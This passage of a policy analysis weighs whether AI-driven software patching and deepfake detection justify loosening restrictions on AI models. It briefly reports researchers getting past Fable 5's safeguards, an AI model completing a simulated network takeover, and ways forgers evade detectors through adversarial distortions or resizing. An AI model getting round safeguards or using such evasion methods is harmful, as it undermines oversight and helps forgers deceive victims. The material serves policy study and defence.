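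Publishing a patch can protect users who install it and endanger those who don't. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same program, and attackers have a 10 percent chance of discovering a flaw in it this year and attacking all of them. Without a patch, the expected number of victims is 100. If publishing a patch is certain to reveal the flaw to attackers, it lowers that number only if more than 900 hospitals install the patch before the attack.

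Now suppose that attackers have better AI and an 80 percent chance of finding the flaw by themselves. The expected number of victims without a patch is then 800, so publishing a patch helps this year if more than 200 hospitals install it in time. Better AI makes it more dangerous to leave a flaw unpatched and gives hospitals less time to install the patch.

### How quickly people install patches

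Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches has some of the most useful figures on installing fixes. Organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that attackers were already exploiting, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43. Lbath and colleagues also cite the 26 percent figure.

These data end in October 2025, more than five months before Glasswing began, so they can't show whether organizations have since become faster or slower. The 26 percent is also not the share of computers patched, since an organization that has patched 99 of its 100 computers has removed most of the exposure but has not fully fixed the flaw.

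When attackers work faster, more computers can be vulnerable to them, even if organizations install patches as quickly as before. Suppose that in every 43 days after a patch is released, half of the computers still without it get it. If attackers need 60 days from the release to build an exploit, 38 percent of the computers are still vulnerable when they finish. If AI cuts this to two days, 97 percent are still vulnerable.

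Automatic updates help, but not enough to close a gap of two days. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which silent updates took 27 days to reach half of the vulnerable computers, compared with 41 days for manual updates. Businesses often test a patch before installing it because a faulty one could shut down their systems.

Attackers do not seem to have sped up so far. Among flaws added to the US government's list of exploited flaws within 90 days of becoming public, the median delay between publication and listing has been 2 to 5 days every year since 2022. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have kept up with the large number of new findings, or that attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale. The records are consistent with both explanations.

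Misjudging why attacks have stayed steady while AI improved is a likely source of excessive loosening. Officials might credit better patching when the real reason is that attackers have been slow to adopt AI. In that case, the apparent protection could disappear once attackers catch up, and any restriction that officials loosened because of it would be too loose.

### Whether flaws will run out

The value of patching also depends on how many flaws are left. Suppose a program has 10 flaws and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is about 40 percent. Fixing 8 of the 10 lowers it to about 10 percent.

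If the program has 100 flaws, the same attacker has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. Fixing 80 of them lowers this by only about a third, to 64 percent. The programmers fixed 80 percent of the flaws in both programs, but this gave much less protection to the one with more flaws left. An official who hears that a company has fixed 80 percent of its known flaws can't judge from this figure alone how well protected its customers are.

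Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively." (A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists.) Mozilla's claim is plausible if good software has a limited number of flaws and AI can find nearly all of them.

Firefox's recent history gives some reason to doubt that software flaws are running out. An earlier Claude model found 22 flaws in it over two weeks, and Mythos Preview then found 271. Months after Mozilla had fixed those, GLM 5.3 found the unpublished sandbox flaw, though it may have been in newer code. Lbath and colleagues see no sign of flaws running out either. Where they could date the code, serious flaws at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often between July and October 2026 as in 2025.

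### Better attackers against the same defenses

On one test, open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview in about four months. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM 5.3, which Z.ai released in August, built complete exploits for part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Other measures suggest a longer delay. Epoch AI puts GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in general hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found gaps of 6 to 10 months in 2025 and shorter ones in 2026.

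The adaptation buffer was long enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws but too short for many open-source maintainers. By early September, after GLM 5.3 had come out, they had patched 421 of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

Closed models have also improved quickly. Mosk describes a test in which the institute had AI models attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 in the institute's April report and was the first model to finish the whole attack, though in only 3 of 10 attempts.

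Nobody was defending the network during the test, so the result does not mean that Mythos Preview could break into any well-run company. Staff who noticed the intrusion and disconnected the affected machines might have stopped the model.

As AI models improve, a measurement of a system's security can become outdated within months. Suppose officials test a company's network with the best model available, and every attempt to break in fails. They might conclude that the network is very secure. Two months later, a more capable model might break in, even though the network's defenses are as strong as before.

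This is a loss of persistence in the formula for actual protection. Installed patches still close the flaws they were meant to close, but a better attacker finds others. A government that loosens a restriction based on such a test therefore needs to repeat the test with each new generation of models.

### The restrictions of June 2026

The best-known loosening in this field came on June 30, 2026, when the US government lifted the controls it had placed on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12. Officials had imposed the controls after researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, and they cited better safeguards and Anthropic's commitments when they lifted the controls. The case provides little evidence of either rational offsetting or excessive compensation under the tests for telling them apart.

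The government lifted its controls in June, an unusually busy month for patching. Major organizations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws that month, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview (Epoch AI, 2026), and companies usually announce a flaw together with its fix. From the timing alone, someone might conclude that the government was responding to improved defenses.

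But the controls lasted only 18 days, and the median organization in Verizon's data took 43 days to fix a flaw, so many of June's patches could not have been protecting people by June 30. Anthropic's new classifier, which blocks the bypass, fits the timing much better than the patches do.

The scope of the decision is harder to interpret. The new classifier dealt with hacking requests, but lifting the controls restored access to all the models' abilities, including those in biology. Officials had imposed the controls because of hacking, so restoring the other abilities was not necessarily a mistake. It would have been a warning sign if they had imposed the controls because of biological risks.

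No public record shows how much protection officials thought patches gave hospitals, banks or power companies. This is the most important missing evidence, because without it nobody can say whether the officials were mistaken. If they had written in an internal memo that the government could lift the controls because Glasswing had already fixed most serious flaws, that would be strong evidence of a mistake, at least about open-source software. Maintainers of that software had patched only 14 percent of the serious flaws reported by late May.

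Commercial pressure may also have contributed, since Anthropic had shut the models off for customers everywhere. Officials could have been satisfied with the new safeguards, worried about the disruption, or both. Private estimates from before June 30 would help show which.

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 on June 9 raises the same difficulty. It gave the public a model from the generation after Mythos Preview about two months after Glasswing began. Anthropic had said in May that it was waiting for safeguards, though the timing could look like a response to the patching done since Glasswing began. An analyst would need to know whether the company had also estimated how many users had installed the new patches, and whether a lower estimate would have delayed the release.

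### How much loosening patching can justify

An analyst judging a future decision would need installation data from after April 2026, weighted toward places where an attack would do the most harm. Glasswing partners could also publish how many of the serious flaws they found are now fixed, without giving details that would help attackers. Otherwise, officials may rely too heavily on the successes that companies choose to announce.

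In the illustrative model, suppose half of the expected harm would come through products like Firefox, where patching provides 60 percent protection, and half through neglected software, where it provides 10 percent. Overall protection is then 35 percent, which would justify lowering stringency from 1.33 to 1.09 and would leave 21.8 units of harm. If officials assume that all software is as well protected as Firefox, they lower stringency to 0.85, and harm comes to 27.7 units, slightly more than the 26.5 before the defense existed.

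The evidence supports giving more access to people who can fix the software they examine. Mozilla turned its findings into patches within a few weeks, while volunteers were still struggling with reports from outside. Lbath and colleagues conclude that AI seems to help most when companies search their own code. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program takes a step in this direction by lifting some safeguards for security professionals. Giving these users more access helps secure software faster and gives attackers little new help, provided the AI company checks who the users are.

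Patching is a much weaker reason to publish a model's weights if the model is better at hacking than any already available. Attackers could use the weights immediately, while many organizations would need weeks or months to install patches for the flaws the model found.

Restricting models no better than GLM 5.3 now keeps little from anyone who can run an open-weight model. A government might be right to drop such a restriction because, as Toner argues, the capability has already spread. But if officials cited better patching as the reason, they would encourage hospitals and other targets to overestimate how safe they are.

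## Deepfake detection: laboratory accuracy and protection in use

A deepfake detector loses its effectiveness sooner than a software patch does. A patch keeps its flaw closed whatever attackers try next, but each new generator can make fakes unlike the ones the detector learned from. The detector's published accuracy can therefore greatly overstate the protection it gives, and even a perfect detector would do little against some harms.

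### The restrictions at stake

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording generated or altered with AI. Companies can keep the weights of their image, voice and video generators private or forbid certain uses. Governments can ban uses such as making sexual images of real people without their consent.

Some restrictions on video generators hinder honest users more than forgers. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov et al., 2026) tested detectors on fake videos of people speaking in public. The researchers used four commercial generators for casual clips and studio interviews. To avoid breaking the platform's terms, they made official statements, such as press briefings, with three open-weight generators on their own computers, which took roughly 3 to 33 minutes per clip. A forger could do the same, which may be a reason to relax the commercial rule whether or not defenses have improved.

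### How a detector learns

Developers train a detector on large numbers of real and fake examples. The detector gives each item a score, and training adjusts it until fakes tend to score higher than real items. The user then picks a threshold, and items that score above it count as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but raises more false alarms.

Developers don't specify what a deepfake detector should look for, so it may learn the faint traces that one kind of generator leaves and then do badly when a new generator leaves different ones. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested an image detector from their own company, BitMind. It separated real images from fakes almost perfectly for 18 of 21 generators but did much worse on one called Hourglass. Many popular generators compose a compressed version of an image and then expand it, whereas Hourglass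 works on the full image. Miyachi and Uys suspect that their detector had partly learned to recognize traces of the expansion, although it also caught fakes from some other generators that skip this step.

Researchers usually report a detector's *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives 50 percent, and a perfect detector gets 100. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, the score at which the detector flags an item as fake, so a detector with a high AUC can still miss most fakes if its threshold is too high.

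### From the laboratory to real fakes

In 2024, deepfake detectors already did much worse in the field than in the laboratory. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected media that users of social networks and a detection website had flagged as suspicious that year. Freely available detectors had done well on older tests, but on this media their AUC was 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images, and many performed close to chance.

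The best commercial tools correctly classified 78 percent of the videos, 89 percent of the audio and 82 percent of the images. The audio figure may be too high, because the researchers sometimes relied partly on commercial detectors to decide which recordings were fake. But people rarely ask a website about an obvious fake, so the collection probably contained more hard cases than a typical social media feed.

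Commercial image tools did better in September 2025, when a Purdue University team tested detectors on political media from social networks. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of these tools classified 93.5 percent of images correctly. A tool that called every image fake would have scored about 86 percent, because that share of the images was fake. The best commercial video tool scored 77 percent, below the 82 percent it would have scored by calling every video fake.

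Results in 2026 vary widely between tools. In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) tested 36 detectors on 100 images they had chosen for difficulty. The best, a commercial tool called Neural Defend, missed only one of the fakes it judged, but it also flagged 3 of the 21 real images. Three other commercial tools raised no false alarms but missed between 65 and 75 percent of the fakes. Of the 36 detectors, 24 missed more than half of the fakes.

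Shykula and colleagues tested nine research detectors for video deepfakes, with designs from 2025 and 2026. The detectors' AUC ranged from 76 to 94 percent on a recent collection of face swaps and similar fakes, but from 44 to 70 percent on clips from seven newer generators. All nine were trained on a collection of fakes published in 2019, so the test shows how badly old training data can hurt a new detector. It doesn't show how well the best commercial tools perform.

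Retraining on new data restored some of the lost performance. When the researchers retrained one detector on clips from a single open-weight generator, its AUC rose from 77 to 96 percent on Google's Veo 3.1 and from 67 to 97 percent on Grok Imagine, but stayed at about 70 percent on Kling 3.0. Retraining it on clips from a different generator lowered its average AUC. Developers can therefore update a detector, but they can't easily predict which new fakes it will then catch.

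A social network that checks millions of genuine posts can't tolerate many false alarms, and AUC doesn't measure how many fakes a detector catches under that limit. Miyachi and Uys set BitMind's detector to wrongly flag only 1 percent of real items and tested it on the media that Chandra and colleagues had collected. It caught 58 percent of the fake images and 24 percent of the fake videos. A company has little reason to publish figures this low about its own product unless they are accurate.

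As of late 2026, the best image detectors can catch most fakes if the user accepts some false alarms. Video detection is much weaker, and none of these evaluations tested detectors on live phone calls.

#### When forgers adapt

A forger can run a fake through detectors before publishing it, or change it slightly to confuse them. Another of BitMind's tests used images to which researchers had added small distortions designed to fool seven other detectors. With false alarms again held to 1 percent, BitMind caught 71 percent of the undistorted fakes, 26 percent of those with moderate distortions and 11 percent of those with the strongest ones. A forger could therefore lower BitMind's detection rate without access to its detector.

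Simpler changes can also make detectors fail. Miyachi and Uys cite results from *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025), in which shrinking the images cut one detector's AUC from 86 to 36 percent. An AUC of 36 percent means the detector usually rated a real image as more suspicious than a fake one.

### What people can spot unaided

Shykula and colleagues also had an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watch silent five-second clips and label each one real or fake. The volunteers caught 52.6 percent of the fakes from the newer generators, compared with 74.5 and 69.8 percent in two collections made largely with face-swapping and lip-syncing tools.

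The researchers describe 52.6 percent as barely above chance, which slightly understates the volunteers' ability. They called only 24 percent of the real clips fake, so they could tell real from fake to some extent. But they could not do so for clips that LTX 2.3, an open-weight generator, made from a frame of a real video. They called those clips fake 25 percent of the time, about as often as real ones.

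Three of the detectors reached an AUC of 80 to 84 percent on the same clips, so software can pick up traces that people miss. People have other advantages outside the laboratory, where they can listen to the sound, check the source and ask whether the speaker would say such a thing. They can also pool their judgments. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) reports that combining the answers of many online workers tends to catch more manipulated videos but can add false alarms.

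### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of fakes and clears 95 percent of real items, and 1 percent of the items on a website are fake. Out of 10,000 items, 100 are fake, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 real items, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 flagged items, or about 16 percent, are fake.

About 99 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct on a test like the one from Purdue, where 86 percent of the images were fake. A company could truthfully report that figure, but the percentage would be much lower on a website with few fakes.

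Even with a stricter threshold, most alarms would be false. At BitMind's 1 percent false-alarm rate, the 10,000 items would produce 99 false alarms. If they were images, the detector would catch 58 of the 100 fakes, and 37 percent of its alarms would be correct. If they were videos, it would catch 24, and about a fifth of its alarms would be correct.

The harm from false alarms depends on what people do after an alarm. If the 10,000 items were requests for large payments, a bank could phone the customer after each of the 590 alarms. It would make about six calls for every fraud it caught, which is little work to stop a large theft. If the items were posts, a social network that automatically deleted all 590 would remove 495 genuine ones.

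### How detection raises perceived protection

Marketing is one source of overconfidence. Lin and colleagues report that several companies advertise accuracy above 98 or 99 percent, while four of the tools they tested scored below 65 percent. (They don't say whether these are the same companies.)

Officials who rely on such claims could loosen a rule much too far. Suppose websites accounting for 80 percent of the expected harm from fake videos use a detector that catches 24 percent of the fakes, and forgers don't adapt. Actual protection is then about 19 percent, which in the illustrative model would justify lowering stringency from 1.33 to 1.21. Officials who think the detector catches 95 percent would expect 76 percent protection and lower stringency to 0.64. Harm would then rise to about 43 units, from 26.5 before anyone had the detector.

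Detection can also lead people to trust misleading content that carries no warning. In 2020, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported an *implied truth effect*. When some false headlines carried warnings, people found the false headlines without warnings more believable, perhaps because they assumed that someone had checked those too. Lin and colleagues worry that labels on social media could create the same false reassurance about unmarked images and videos, including misleading ones made without AI.

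Trusting unmarked items more is reasonable if the checking is good. Suppose again that 1 percent of videos are fake. If a website marks everything that the 95 percent detector flags, only 0.05 percent of the unmarked videos are fake. If it uses the detector that catches 24 percent of fakes, 0.77 percent of the unmarked videos are fake, which is not much less than the original 1 percent. Viewers cannot easily tell which detector the website uses.

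Mandatory labels could have a similar effect. The EU has required labels on deepfakes since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If viewers come to expect a label on every fake, they might be more likely to believe a forger who ignores the rule.

Newer experiments suggest that AI labels achieve only part of what their supporters hope. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, of whom half saw a text labeled as AI-generated and half saw it unlabeled. The label made the text seem less accurate but had limited broader effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it,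 some that a human expert had, and others nothing about the author. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups.

Both experiments used text, and "AI-generated" doesn't mean "false", so a warning that a video is fake might work better. They also compared labeled messages with unlabeled ones, and did not test how labels on some items change trust in others. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) points out a related gap in an earlier experiment on image labels, which used only misleading AI-generated images and so couldn't show how labels affect belief in misinformation that uses ordinary photographs. An implied truth effect for deepfakes is plausible, but these experiments don't show how large it would be.

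### Which harms detection reduces

Accurate detection is useful only if someone can act on the result. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was fake. A warning during the call could have prevented the loss, because the fraud depended on the employee believing the call was real.

Research has concentrated on fake videos of public figures rather than live scams. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, classified 389 papers on detecting particular kinds of deepfake. Of these, 276 dealt with fake videos of public figures, 111 covered audio, and none dealt mainly with live scams. The audio papers almost entirely covered recordings that a detector could analyze without time pressure. During a phone call, a detector has to produce a result within seconds, and compression distorts the traces it looks for.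 Live scams are therefore under-researched, although they are one of the harms that detection could help with most.

Deepfakes did not cause the disaster for public figures that many had predicted for 2024. Raza finds no documented case in which a fake video decided a national election that year, and notes that journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users identified most of the fakes that circulated. Officials should therefore not credit detection software with preventing the predicted harm.

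Sexual deepfakes can cause harm without deceiving anyone. Students who pass around a fake nude image of a classmate may all know that it is fake, but the classmate is humiliated anyway. A detector can help a website find and remove such images, and its results can help the victim convince an employer or a parent that an image is fake. But a detector can't make people forget the image or delete the copies in private chats.

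The harm from sexual deepfakes is large and growing. Raza cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, which assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In South Korea, sexual deepfakes affected more than 500 schools in 2024, and over 80 percent of the identified suspects were minors. Raza recommends putting more effort into stopping such images on people's devices and as they spread, instead of detecting them afterward.

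### The EU ban on nudification apps

Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned the sale and use of AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Besides "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes, the ban that negotiators agreed on in May also covered general systems that companies sell without reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026).

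The officials behind the ban justified it by the harm the apps do, rather than by saying that the images fool people. Michael McNamara, one of the lawmakers responsible for the ban, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the vote, that the apps exist to humiliate and degrade people, overwhelmingly women. Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, argued that removing an image after the harm is done, or disclosing its origin, is far from enough. If they are right, better detectors would give the EU hardly any reason to relax the ban.

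The same law also postponed some of the AI Act's other deadlines, so the EU was not only tightening its AI rules. A narrow ban like this has an advantage over a general limit on image generators. In the illustrative model, suppose fraud and sexual images each cause half of the expected harm, and detection removes 60 percent of the harm from fraud but none from sexual images, so overall protection is 30 percent. With a single rule for both, the best stringency is 1.13, and harm and burden add up to 35.4. With two rules, each carrying half the burden, the government can lower stringency to 0.85 for fraud and keep it at 1.33 for sexual images, which reduces the total to 34.2.

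These figures assume that the government can enforce both rules. On the first day of the ban, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed a regulator. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services. One day is too short to judge a law, but if the sites stay up, the EU will have a reason to change how it enforces the ban and no evidence that people have become safer.

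### How much loosening detection can justify

The case for some loosening is strongest where the harm depends on deception and someone can easily check a detector's alarms. Banks, newsrooms and companies can all use a detector that makes mistakes, because a person can investigate before acting. Even a modest chance of catching a fake is valuable to them.

Regular updates can also slow a detector's decline. Miyachi and Uys tested three versions of BitMind's video detector on the same set of recent videos. The November 2025 version had an AUC of 86 percent, and the April 2026 version had an AUC of 94 percent. The later version had trained on output from the same generators, so this comparison tests the effect of updating rather than how well a detector handles something new. But the April version flagged 80 percent of fake videos and 92 percent of fake images made more than two months after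 its release. Those results used a looser threshold, at which the detector wrongly flagged 14 percent of real videos in a separate test.

Some defenses against deepfakes don't need a detector. For example, a company can require employees to call a colleague back on a known number before any large transfer, which works even if the fake is flawless. Widespread use of such checks would be a sounder reason to relax limits on voice and video generators than a high score in a detection test.

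Looser rules would also help filmmakers, teachers and satirists, who have honest reasons to generate a fake press conference. A commercial platform that forbids it burdens them, while forgers turn to open-weight generators. Letting identified users make such videos seems reasonable now, especially if the platform keeps records and can withdraw access. Detection supports relaxing limits on still images more than on video, because image detectors work better. It gives little support for relaxing limits on voice cloning until someone has shown that detectors work during real phone calls.

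An analyst who asks officials how many fakes they expect a detector to stop should also ask what false alarm rate their estimate assumes. If the estimate matches the advertised accuracy rather than the results of a recent field test, it is probably too high. A government that cited better fraud detection as a reason to allow nudification apps would clearly fail the scope test.

Publishing the weights of a more capable generator is much harder to justify. Forgers could modify it until its output got past the detectors. People could also use the weights to make sexual images, which harm their victims even when everyone can tell they are fake.
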